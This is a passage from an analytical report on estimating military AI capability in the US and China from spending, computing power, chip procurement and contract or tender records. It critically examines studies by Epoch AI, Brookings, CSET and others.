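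The choice of share can easily outweigh every other factor. The next table applies the same shares to two large sums. The first is the $420 billion of US infrastructure spending, and the second is Chinese government venture funding. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a brief from the Stanford University research centre SCCEI, reports that Chinese government venture funds invested $912 billion in a decade. That averages $91 billion a year, or about $18 billion for AI if we again assume that AI received 20%.

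| Military share | US companies' AI infrastructure, 2025 | Chinese government funds' AI investment, average year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $4.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 10% | $42 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 50% | $210 billion | $9.1 billion |
| 100% | $420 billion | $18.2 billion |

The two columns cover different kinds of money, so they do not show which country is ahead, but they do show how much a comparison can depend on an unstated assumption about the military share. If 0.4% of the US infrastructure spending were military, it would equal the Pentagon's whole AI request for fiscal 2025. An analyst who counted all the Chinese money as military but only 1% of the American money would put China ahead by more than four to one. Reversing the two shares would put the United States ahead by more than 2,000 to one.

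The real shares may well differ between the countries, but an analyst who uses different shares should give evidence for the difference. For shared infrastructure, the best evidence would be the proportion of computing time that military users use, which companies rarely publish.

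## Computing power as an indicator

Computing power, or compute, is a promising substitute for spending figures because AI cannot work without it and it requires physical hardware. Developers need compute to train a model, and users need more each time they run it. Most compute comes from accelerators, which are chips specialised for AI calculation. Manufacturing, shipping, powering and cooling these chips can each leave public evidence.

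Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, uses the H100-equivalent. It divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures a chip's maximum speed, which chips rarely reach in practice.

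### Three kinds of military compute

Armed forces use compute in three main forms. Training clusters link thousands of accelerators with fast connections so that they can all work on one model. Classified cloud capacity runs finished models for analysts and planners in secure data centres owned by the government or a company. Small computers on drones, vehicles and missiles run compact models where power is scarce and the network may fail. The Department of War's infrastructure plan has similar layers: a "strategic training core", regional centres alongside the combatant commands, and containerised computers for units in the field.

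If the three were added together, the small computers would barely affect the total. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones, each with a chip a hundredth as fast as an H100. Together those chips amount to 100 H100-equivalents, or 0.05% of the capacity of Colossus, the AI company xAI's 200,000-chip cluster. The drones might still matter more than the cluster in a battle.

| Kind of compute | Best public evidence | What outsiders usually cannot see |
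|---|---|---|
| Training clusters | Announcements, power supply, satellite images, chip sales | Secret sites, and who uses the chips |
| Classified cloud capacity | Contracts and rental prices | The military's share of a shared data centre |
| Computers on vehicles and weapons | Orders for equipment, captured examples | How many are in service, and with what software |

### How outsiders count chips

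The most thorough public count of large clusters is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025). They searched the web for announcements, added existing lists of supercomputers, and looked up each system's chips, owner and location. Their dataset has about 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, each with at least 1% of the performance of the leading system when it opened. They estimate that it covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Coverage is uneven, with about half of Meta's capacity included and none of Apple's.

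When an owner does not publish the number of chips at a site, analysts can estimate it from the site's power supply. Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. A site with a 150-megawatt supply could therefore run about 100,000 similar chips. This conversion goes out of date, because Pilz and colleagues found that the computing leading systems do per watt rose 34% a year. At that rate, the same supply would support about 80% more computing after two years.

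Satellite images can show new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Epoch AI has stopped updating the dataset of clusters and now directs readers to a database of individual data centres that includes satellite analysis. But an image does not show who uses a building. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Army offered to lease land at nine bases for commercial data centres. It would consider only proposals that included a power plant for the data centre. DefenseScoop reported in March that the Army had already picked companies for similar projects at Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground. From above, such a site could easily look like a military supercomputer, because it would have a fence, a power plant and soldiers nearby.

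Sales figures cover far more chips than lists of clusters do. Epoch AI uses sellers' revenue and average prices to estimate how many accelerators exist, then divides them among owners using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. For Nvidia's sales to China, it relies largely on reported revenue from chips such as the H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. A sale appears in these figures when the chip reaches its first buyer, often a company that assembles servers, so weeks or months may pass before anyone can use it. The category "China" means companies based in China, not the Chinese government. Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips separately.

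Rented capacity is harder to measure, but a contract's price can sometimes be used to estimate the number of chips. In January 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, a Chinese university that researches missiles and military aircraft, rented a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips for seven months. The price was 441,700 yuan, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). If the university could use the server around the clock, it paid about 11 yuan ($1.60) per chip per hour. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force agreed to spend 20 million yuan on similar rentals. At the university's hourly rate, that would rent about 210 chips for a year.

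None of these methods covers the small computers on weapons. Investigators can take apart a captured drone and identify its processor, but they then have to guess how many other drones carry the same one.

### How much capacity governments own

The share of capacity owned by governments and universities in Pilz and colleagues' dataset fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. Companies owned about 80% in 2025, and the rest had mixed ownership. The largest known public system, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or 22% of the performance of Colossus.

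The military share of computing power is unknown. Pilz and colleagues class owners as private, public or mixed, with no separate category for armed forces. Such a category would be difficult to define. The laboratory that houses El Capitan, for example, designs nuclear weapons but belongs to the Department of Energy. The reported public share could be too high because governments tend to be more open than companies about their supercomputers, or too low because a dataset built from announcements and news articles would not include a secret military cluster.

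Comparisons between countries also depend on the choice of unit. The American systems in the dataset have 4.8 times the capacity of the Chinese ones in 16-bit calculations, but 7.7 times as many H100-equivalents. The second measure gives less weight to older chips that cannot do faster, less precise 8-bit calculations. Neither ratio compares the two countries' armed forces.

### What $29.5 billion would buy

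A budget figure can be converted into computing capacity with a simple formula:

capacity = budget × share spent on accelerators ÷ price per chip × performance per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' maximum speed that users get in practice. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data, for each other and for new work. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% for large training runs.

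The Pentagon's request of $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal, which Congress has not funded, is a good test of the formula. Only part of the money would go on chips. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon wants to build hardened, secure data centres at several sites while it buys the first chips to put in them.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that about 30% of Microsoft's and Meta's capital spending went to Nvidia in 2024, so the low case assumes a 30% share for accelerators. The high case assumes 60%, because those companies' capital spending also covers things unrelated to AI.

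The low case uses the cost of the hardware in Colossus, about $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip, including servers and networking but not the building. The high case uses Google's reported order for 400,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips at about $15 billion, or $37,500 each, and assumes that each is 2.5 times as fast as an H100.

| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $29.5 billion | $29.5 billion |
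| Share spent on accelerators | 30% | 60% |
| Price per chip | $35,000 | $37,500 |
| Number of chips | 253,000 | 472,000 |
| Performance per chip (H100 = 1) | 1 | 2.5 |
| Rated capacity, in H100-equivalents | 253,000 | 1.18 million |
| Utilisation | 20% | 40% |
| Capacity in use, in H100-equivalents | 51,000 | 472,000 |

The high result is more than nine times the low one for the same budget. The share spent on accelerators and the utilisation rate each account for a factor of two. The rest comes from the newer chips, which cost 7% more but do 2.5 times the work. Buying later would probably raise the result above the high case, because the chips in leading systems became 1.6 times as fast each year. A long construction delay could push the result below the low case, at least for a few years.

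Even the low case would be a large system by government standards, with a rated capacity almost six times El Capitan's and slightly more than Colossus's. But it would be under 2% of the more than 15 million H100-equivalents counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and the high case would be about 8%. Those percentages will shrink by the time the Pentagon could build either system, because the world's stock of AI chips is growing fast.

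If the project went ahead, outsiders could use its power demand to check which case was nearer the truth. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, the low case would need about 380 megawatts and the high case at least 700. The high figure is a minimum because newer chips draw more power. Demand on that scale is hard to hide at a single site but easier to overlook if the Pentagon divides it among several.

### Owned and rented compute

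Counting only the chips an army owns can understate its AI capability, because it can also rent chips, or license a finished model and have the supplier provide them. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the world's leading AI companies, rent the vast majority of the chips they use from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

The Pentagon does both. Its GenAI.mil service now includes Grok and ChatGPT as well as Gemini, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The Pentagon paid for almost none of the compute that trained those models. In September 2026 the department was preparing to move all of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). A switch like that could make the software better or worse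 within weeks without changing the number of chips the government owns.

Counting the computing power that organizations use, instead of what they own, would solve much of this problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) does this for five leading AI developers, estimating the capacity each has for research, training and running models. Doing the same for armed forces would be hard without the cloud companies' figures for military use.

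The computing power a force owns may be a better measure of what it can depend on in a war than the computing power it can get from commercial suppliers. A supplier can withdraw its model or fall out with the government, and commercial sites may be exposed to attack. DefenseScoop reported in March 2026 that drones had hit three Amazon Web Services facilities. A military data centre could also be a target, but the force that owns it can decide how well to protect it and whose work has priority.

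### How better algorithms change the meaning of a chip

A chip's rated speed is fixed, but the chip can produce better AI over time as algorithms improve. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that these improvements let developers train a model of a given ability with about a sixth of the compute they needed a year earlier.

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. He reported that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 calculations each, and that public estimates of its training compute had typically been too high. Anthropic is one of the most closely watched AI companies in the world, so outsiders should expect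 larger errors when they estimate the compute of a secret military project.

An H100 chip does about 10^15 16-bit calculations per second at full speed, or 4 × 10^14 at 40% utilisation. At 40% utilisation, about 32,000 of them would reach Kaplan's threshold of 10^26 calculations in three months. They would cost $1.1 billion at Colossus's prices. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling at Ho and colleagues' rate, about 5,300 chips could train an equally capable model a year later, and about 900 the year after that.

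Compute is still important. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, partly because researchers need it to find better algorithms. The 32,000 chips also cover only one final training run, not the experiments before it. A military does not automatically benefit from improvements that companies keep secret.

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that in May 2025 a PLA research laboratory asked for 16 H100s to use with two Chinese open models, one with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and one with 32 billion. At two bytes per parameter, the larger model takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of two H100s, so the laboratory could have run several copies on 16.

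Running AI for hundreds of thousands of staff would take many more chips, but a small unit can do a lot with a few servers. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China's economy and security, similarly argues that open models reduce the compute needed for effective deployment, so China can build up industrial data with less need for the most advanced chips. Compute is therefore a better indicator of whether a country can train the best models than of how widely it uses AI.

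### Nvidia and Huawei chips in PLA purchases

WireScreen, a company that analyses Chinese business records, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a particular accelerator. The most common is Nvidia's A100, which appears in 177 records, although the United States banned its sale to China in October 2022. The A800, a version Nvidia made to comply with the ban, appears in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers came from every major PLA service branch.

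The procurement records are strong evidence that many PLA units want American chips, although Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them for security reasons. His argument has some support, since McFaul and Bresnick found that many procurement requests require domestic technology. Huawei processors also make up a growing share of those the PLA runs, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group (FDD, 2026).

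The records are much weaker evidence of how many chips the PLA has. One record might cover two chips and another a thousand, and some cover requests the PLA may never have filled. McFaul and Bresnick, who reviewed hundreds of requests for American AI hardware from 2023 to 2026, write that they cannot assess the scale of use from their documents. If each of the 540 records stood for 16 chips, like the laboratory's request, the total would be about 8,600 over seven years, or 4% of the number in Colossus. The actual average per record could easily be several times higher or lower.

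The largest contract that WireScreen documents was 396 million yuan ($55 million) for a cluster of 474 servers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. At Colossus's prices, this would pay for about 1,600 accelerators. The university may have received fewer, because export controls make chips more expensive in China. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical paid 874,700 yuan for two H200s, or about $63,000 each, 1.8 times the price per chip in Colossus. Some of the difference is probably because the order was so small. The buyer was the university's management school, so even a sale to a blacklisted military university may have little to do with weapons.

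Larger sums in the news mostly concern civilian projects. Reuters found more than $3 billion in Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026) puts the total at $3.2 billion, including planned investments, signed contracts and completed installations. The projects belong to local governments, state-owned companies, cloud providers and universities. Even if the full $3.2 billion were spent on hardware at Colossus's prices, it would buy about 91,000 chips, less than half the number in Colossus.

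Counts of Nvidia chips also cover a shrinking part of China's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI compute by rated speed, though its chips may perform less well in practice. The US-China commission's 2026 annual report found that Huawei's and Cambricon's chips still trailed the best American ones.

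Export data do not include chips that Huawei sells within China, but production figures can set an upper limit on how many the PLA could have received. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* gives a reported output of 750,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips in a year. If the PLA received 5% of them, it would have 37,500, but nobody outside China knows the real share.

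### How export controls encourage concealment

Export controls give Chinese buyers and their suppliers a reason to hide purchases they once made openly. WireScreen found 374 companies in the PLA's supply network, some with a single employee and a single customer. Some had changed their business from food trading to selling chips on the day they changed their name. Military units also asked suppliers to put Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, so the purchase would look domestic.

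Some requests don't name a chip, so a keyword count of chip names would miss them. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls* notes that researchers sometimes had to identify the model from its specifications.

Civilian institutions buy chips in similar ways. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes purchases by universities in at least six Chinese cities, often from regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products. Larger suppliers also take part. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) found that at least 23 Chinese companies that Nvidia lists as partners had won bids since 2022 to supply blacklisted organisations with military ties. The records did not show that every deal included Nvidia products, so not all 23 can be counted as chip suppliers.

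Renting computing power lets a military use chips without bringing them across a border. Under the Joint Logistics Support Force's agreement, the chips can stay in a commercial data centre while the military sends its work there. Since January 2026, US rules have required exporters of some chips to guard against remote use by military customers, but remote use is much harder to check than a shipment.

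Publishing data on computing clusters can make their owners more secretive. Epoch AI removes the names of Chinese clusters from its public dataset and rounds their specifications, because of reports that attention from American think tanks had made Chinese owners less open. Pilz and colleagues judge that this secrecy had not reduced their coverage by 2025. But if the number of PLA records naming the H100 fell next year, outsiders could not tell whether the PLA had bought fewer of the chips, switched to Huawei, or learned to leave the name out.

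### What a chip count can rule out

Compute is most useful for setting an upper limit on what a force could have trained by itself. If the National University of Defense Technology paid the same prices as were paid for Colossus's chips, its cluster had at most about 1,600 chips. Performing 10^26 calculations in three months takes 32,000 chips, so the cluster would have needed about five years. The PLA is unlikely to have used it to train a model on the scale of the largest Claude models of 2026, but could have used it to train smaller specialised models, such as one that recognises ships.

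Such a limit does not last long. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling sixfold a year, within two years the same 1,600 chips would be enough to train a model as capable as one that now takes 32,000, provided the university had the necessary data, staff and methods. The limit also applies only to training. McFaul and Bresnick found PLA requests for systems that use models DeepSeek and Alibaba had already trained. Estimating the best model available to the PLA therefore requires looking at the compute of China's AI companies as well as the PLA's own.

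Chip counts are less useful as a lower limit on AI capability, because accelerators have many other uses. A PLA cyber unit wanted A100-class servers that could run the password-cracking program hashcat. Northwestern Polytechnical rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluids. Both tasks may have military value, but neither requires AI. Even when the chips are used for AI, the model they run, the quality of its training data and whether anyone in the field uses the results cannot be determined from the number of chips. Procurement documents sometimes describe the intended task, so they usefully supplement a hardware count.

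## Contracts and tenders as indicators

Procurement records link money to a buyer, a supplier and a task, so they indicate capability more directly than a budget request or a count of chips. The United States and China both publish them in large numbers. But many counts give the same weight to a unit's first enquiry about a product as to its fifth yearly payment for software it uses every day.

### From tender to renewal

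A US contract record normally names the buyer and supplier and gives dates, an industry code, the pricing method and a short description of the work. It also lists the money obligated so far and the contract's potential value, or ceiling. A Chinese award notice names the winner and its closest rivals, and usually gives a price.

Suppose a navy wants software that picks out ships in satellite images. It publishes a tender, chooses a bidder and signs a contract with a ceiling of $15 million. Its first order is a $400,000 trial. The company delivers the software six months later. The navy tests it, then pays $3 million for one-year licences for 20 ships and renews them the following year.

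| Step | What an outsider learns | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Tender | The navy wants the software | Whether anyone can supply it |
| Award | It has chosen a supplier | How much it will order |
| Order | It has committed money | Whether the software will arrive and work |
| Delivery | It has the software | Whether crews use it |
| Renewal | It will pay again after trying it | How well the software would do in a war |

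A total of contract ceilings would include $15 million at the award, before the navy had ordered anything. The project would also add just one to a count of contracts, whether it ended after the trial or spread to the whole fleet.

A renewal is the strongest evidence in the table because the buyer has already used the product. It doesn't prove quality, because replacing software can be expensive and troublesome, and a navy may keep paying for a mediocre product to avoid that. The lack of a renewal is also ambiguous, because a force that likes a tool may build its own version. The stronger evidence is harder to find, since governments advertise tenders to attract bidders but have no such reason to publicise a delivery.

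### The Brookings count of US contracts

Three reports from Brookings, a Washington think tank, count US government contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. The latest, from May 2026, compares three batches of contracts:

| | First batch | Second batch | Third batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Oct 2016 – Jan 2022 | Jan 2022 – Sept 2023 | Sept 2023 – March 2026 |
| Contracts | 472 | 489 | 1,743 |
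| Obligations | $261 million | $675 million | $7.2 billion |
| Potential value | $355 million | $4.6 billion | $91.8 billion |
| Potential value ÷ obligations | 1.4 | 6.8 | 12.8 |
| Obligations per month | $4 million | $34 million | $240 million |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. In the first batch, agencies had already obligated most of the contracts' potential value. By the third, potential value was almost 13 times obligations. Between the second and third batches, potential value rose twentyfold while obligations rose almost elevenfold, so potential value shows a much steeper trend.

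Even elevenfold overstates the growth, because the second batch covers about 20 months and the third about 30. Monthly obligations grew about sevenfold. The same correction raises the growth between the first two batches from 2.6-fold to about eightfold, because the first batch covers more than five years. The monthly figures suggest that spending had been growing quickly for years, rather than suddenly taking off after 2023 as the totals imply.

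The monthly figures depend on dates that Brookings has changed. *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024) gives the period of the second batch as the year to August 2023. That would make the second batch's average $56 million a month and cut the later growth to about fourfold.

### What is behind the $91.8 billion ceiling

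The Pentagon's 1,319 contracts account for $90.7 billion of the potential value in the third batch, an average of $69 million each. The 424 contracts from other agencies average less than $3 million.

In the second batch, contracts of two standard sizes made up $4.1 billion of the $4.6 billion in potential value. Larson and colleagues counted 226 with a ceiling of $15 million and 25 with a ceiling of $30 million. Agencies had not obligated any money under these 251 contracts. Larson and colleagues suggest that officials had set the ceilings at the most they were authorised to sign for. If so, the $4.1 billion reflects limits on signing authority more than plans for AI.

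Some of the Pentagon's 1,319 contracts in the third batch must have ceilings far above $30 million. If each had a $30 million ceiling, the total would be $39.6 billion, less than half the actual figure. Dawson, Denford and Desouza's *Federal AI Spending in 2026* lists Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the companies that dominate total contract value. The agreements the Pentagon signed with four AI companies in July 2025 would make up less than 1% of its total, even at their full $200 million each.

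Most of the potential value is in contracts where the agency and the company agree a price for each order. Several of the leading companies sell a wide range of technical services, so some of their largest contracts probably include a lot of work other than AI. As with a keyword count of budget lines, one mention of AI is enough for the whole contract to be counted.

Lists in the trade press can be worse. ExecutiveGov's list of the biggest defence AI contracts of 2025 begins with a $20 billion Treasury Department agreement for cybersecurity services. Brookings cannot have counted this agreement at full value, because its total for all agencies outside the Pentagon is about $1.1 billion.

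Contracts with large ceilings are weak evidence of a shift from experimentation to implementation when nobody has ordered anything under them. In 2024, Larson and colleagues interpreted a wave of such contracts as that shift. Two years later, after $87 billion in potential contract value, Brookings concluded that the government was still in "the experimental phase of AI".

A high ceiling is still a sign that a force could expand its use of AI quickly if it finds the money. Officials have to define the work and choose a supplier before they sign a contract, so units can then order much faster than if they had to start from nothing. Part of the gap between ceilings and obligations may also close, because units have had less time to place orders under recent contracts.

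### Counts that do not reconcile

The Brookings reports differ in their contract figures as well as their dates. The first, *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, found 663 contracts worth over $1 billion. The later reports give that study's results as 472 contracts with a potential value of $355 million, without explaining the reduction.

AI Solutions had the most contracts in the first batch, with 69 of the 472, mostly from NASA. AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences also appeared often. The search may have picked up some contracts because the company's name contained "AI", not because the work involved it. No company had more than four contracts in the second batch, so the later search seems to have avoided this mistake, if the earlier one made it.

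The 2024 and 2026 reports both list 657 Pentagon contracts in the second batch, although that batch contains only 489 contracts in total. The 657 probably includes the 254 Pentagon contracts from the first batch. If the dollar amounts are also cumulative, new obligations in the second batch were only $414 million, and the later monthly growth was more than tenfold.

Excluding the 251 contracts without orders reveals another problem. The remaining potential value is about $0.4 billion, but obligations were $675 million, and an agency cannot normally commit more than a contract allows. Some records may have lacked a potential value.

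*From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), a follow-up article, adds another error. It reports that obligations rose 966%, from $355 million to $7.2 billion. The percentage is right for a starting point of $675 million. The $355 million is the potential value of the first batch, and starting from that figure, the rise would be more than 1,900%.

Other counts of US contracts show different rates of growth. GovWin's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) puts government-wide AI obligations at $5.6 billion over three fiscal years, with growth of only 6% over the period. That total averages about $156 million a month, more than four times the Brookings figure for the second batch. Fortune (2024) counted about $670 million in Pentagon AI contracts in the two years after the release of ChatGPT, an increase of 20%. That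 is about $28 million a month, roughly the same rate as in Brookings' second batch, which included $557 million in Pentagon obligations, according to TIME.

These counts could all be roughly right if most of the growth came after September 2024, when GovWin's period ends. But some of the sevenfold rise may reflect a change in wording, like the one Cornillie found in budget descriptions. GovWin's much larger total suggests that agencies were already buying a lot of AI that a search for two terms in contract descriptions would miss. The latest Brookings average of $240 million a month is only about 50% higher than GovWin's earlier $156 million. The two methods differ too much for that to be a good estimate of growth, but it is a reason to doubt the sevenfold figure.

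### Who wins the PLA's AI contracts

China publishes no data on contract obligations, so analysts have to rely on procurement notices. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (CSET, 2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou examined 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected the notices with keywords and a language model, and checked a sample of the model's work by hand. They defined "AI-related" broadly, including vehicles that may be autonomous, AI chips and data labelling, but excluding medical systems.

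In total, 3,789 organisations appeared as bidders and 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues then counted subsidiaries under their parent organisations where they could, and looked more closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

| Type of repeat winner | Number | Known contract value | Average priced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
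| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

Nontraditional vendors are companies that do not report state ownership, though some probably have hidden ties to the state. About two-thirds of them were founded after 2010. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but state-owned companies received 63% of the known contract value. The same study could therefore be cited to show that private companies lead the PLA's AI supply or that state-owned companies do, depending on whether one counts contracts or their value.

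The state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, which makes military radars and drone software, won the most contracts, with 90. Northwestern Polytechnical University won 33. Among nontraditional vendors, the speech and language company iFlytek Digital won the most, with 20, including one for a translation system and another for decision-support software.

All three groups won just over 60% of the contracts they bid for. McFaul and colleagues take this as a sign that state-owned companies face real competition, at least for these contracts. But each notice lists only the three best bids, so the true success rates must be lower and may not be so similar. Most of the contracts are also small, and state-owned companies still have considerable protection when the PLA buys major weapons.

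The number of notices rose 20%, from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study gives the increase as 16%. Their value rose 12.5%. McFaul and colleagues could not compare full years because some notices from early 2023 were missing.

The 2,090 notices that list a price total $535.5 million. The average is $256,000, close to the average in *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET's study of contracts from 2020. If the other 767 contracts had the same average price, the total would be $732 million. If they instead matched the average for state-owned companies' contracts, it would be $1.1 billion. Research institutions' contracts lacked a price more often than other suppliers' did, so the missing prices are not a random sample.

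An award notice is good evidence that the PLA has found a supplier and knows roughly what it wants to pay, but weaker evidence that the work succeeded. Repeat awards to the same company are slightly better evidence of success, because a buyer is unlikely to return to a company that failed badly. But the contracts may come from different units for unrelated products, so a repeat award is not the same as a renewal.

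### What a request for proposals proves

Probasco and colleagues examined an earlier step in the process, using more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in the same two years. None was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months for the work.

The requests vary widely. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances greater than 200 miles. Another wanted a security system with over 1,000 cameras and 250 drones. Several asked for software that could identify submarines from sonar data, an important task for a navy worried about American submarines. Others asked for software to generate deepfakes or software to detect them.

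A request is good evidence of interest, because someone in the PLA identified a need, described it in detail and was willing to share it with potential suppliers. When many units request similar things, as they did with undersea detection, the need is probably a priority for the PLA as a whole.

The technical details can mislead because they describe what the buyer hopes to get. One request was for cameras that could identify a person from the side of the face with up to 97% accuracy, but the winning company's cameras might not meet that requirement or might never be delivered. Probasco and colleagues say the documents do not show whether the PLA adopted any of the products. In some cases they could not tell whether a project involved AI, and they generally included it if it seemed likely.

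They interpret the small budgets and short deadlines as signs that the PLA is experimenting and expects many projects to fail. This is plausible, but the sample may exaggerate how much of the PLA's work is experimental. Public requests are one way for the PLA to find companies outside its usual circle, and small trials suit that purpose. Larger projects with established suppliers may never be advertised publicly.

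The share of planned purchases that led to a contract could be well above the roughly one-third that comes from dividing the 2,857 awards by the 9,000 requests. The requests include announcements of an intention to buy, requests for price quotations and open tenders, so a single purchase could appear two or three times. The PLA may also leave some awards unpublished.

The number of tenders found also depends on how the search is done. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) found 1,617 by searching records going back to 2020 for two Chinese words that roughly mean "smart" and "intelligence". CSET found more than five times as many in just two years of records.

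### Tenders that name DeepSeek

Some recent tenders name the AI model that the PLA wants. The most common choice appears to be a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that lets anyone download its main models. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation article, identifies dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies won most of the resulting contracts.

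This research covers awards as well as requests. One winner, Shanxi 100 Trust, has defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan, or at least a few million dollars. Those contracts are for computers that can run AI, so they do not establish which models the buyers run or for what purpose.

Reuters' *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival family of models. Reuters could not verify all the tenders in Jamestown's research. It also could not determine whether anyone had supplied the robot dogs requested in a November 2024 PLA tender, which were meant to scout in groups and clear explosives.

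It is hard to judge how common DeepSeek tenders are. Cheung and Lau report that the PLA's procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day. At that rate, it would take 34 days to match the 850,000 records that Datenna has collected since 2020. Either Datenna has a small fraction of the notices or the two figures cover different things. Either way, tenders naming DeepSeek are a tiny share of what the PLA buys.

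By 2026 the PLA was naming more models. In November two committees of the US House of Representatives published an investigation that drew on PLA procurement records. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes several of these records. In October 2024 a buyer wanted models from the Chinese company Zhipu for an office network. In January 2026 another wanted servers for a command system that could work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. A document from May listed four families of models that had to run on a military network with no internet connection.

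The investigation also found a notice of 10 July for a cyber range, a closed network where personnel practise attack and defence. The notice specified DeepSeek, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The committees identified no real operation in which the PLA had used the model. The report's table of contents lists a classified annex (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), so the committees may have had more evidence than they made public.

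McFaul and Bresnick quote the same two phrases from a March 2025 notice by a military unit in Anhui province, also for a cyber range that would use DeepSeek. The later notice might be a second attempt to buy the same system, an expansion of it, or another unit's copy of the specification. Simply counting notices would give two DeepSeek projects in all three cases. If the first tender had failed and the unit was trying again, the second notice would be evidence of less progress than the first one suggested.

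McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA "is actively adopting" commercial language models. Most of their examples are requests, which support a weaker claim, and they acknowledge that the documents do not allow comprehensive conclusions about adoption. The examples are better evidence of how the PLA intends to use the models. In August 2025, a unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate documents, extract key information, analyse flight paths and compare images. The request is detailed enough to suggest that the unit had thought about how its staff would use the system.

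Tenders that name a model can show what some units want to do with it, but they are a poor measure of how widely the PLA uses it. A unit can download DeepSeek's models for free and run them on computers it already owns, without leaving a procurement record. Companies can also build a product on DeepSeek and sell it under another name. A lack of tenders therefore would not show that the PLA had no interest in a model.

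### What the records leave out

Secrecy can make a successful project look like a failed one in public contract records. According to McFaul and colleagues, a Chinese company that completes a public contract successfully may then gain access to contracts that the PLA awards by invitation. The public record would show a small trial with no follow-up, as it would if the trial had failed. In the United States, too, a project can leave the public record because it has moved to a classified programme.

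GAO found that US agencies had used agreements outside the federal acquisition regulations to develop more advanced AI. The Pentagon's main agreement of this type is the "other transaction", which it often uses for prototypes. An analyst who searches only for contracts can miss these agreements. If the Pentagon works through a consortium, the record may name the organisation that manages the consortium rather than the company that writes the software.

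GAO also found that companies sometimes offered AI to agencies that had not asked for it. As with budget lines, an AI feature added to existing software may not appear in the contract record. Improvements to AI bought as a continuing service may not appear either. If a contract specifies a number of analysed images per month, for example, the company could replace the model several times without a new purchase, and the capability could improve considerably with no change in the record.

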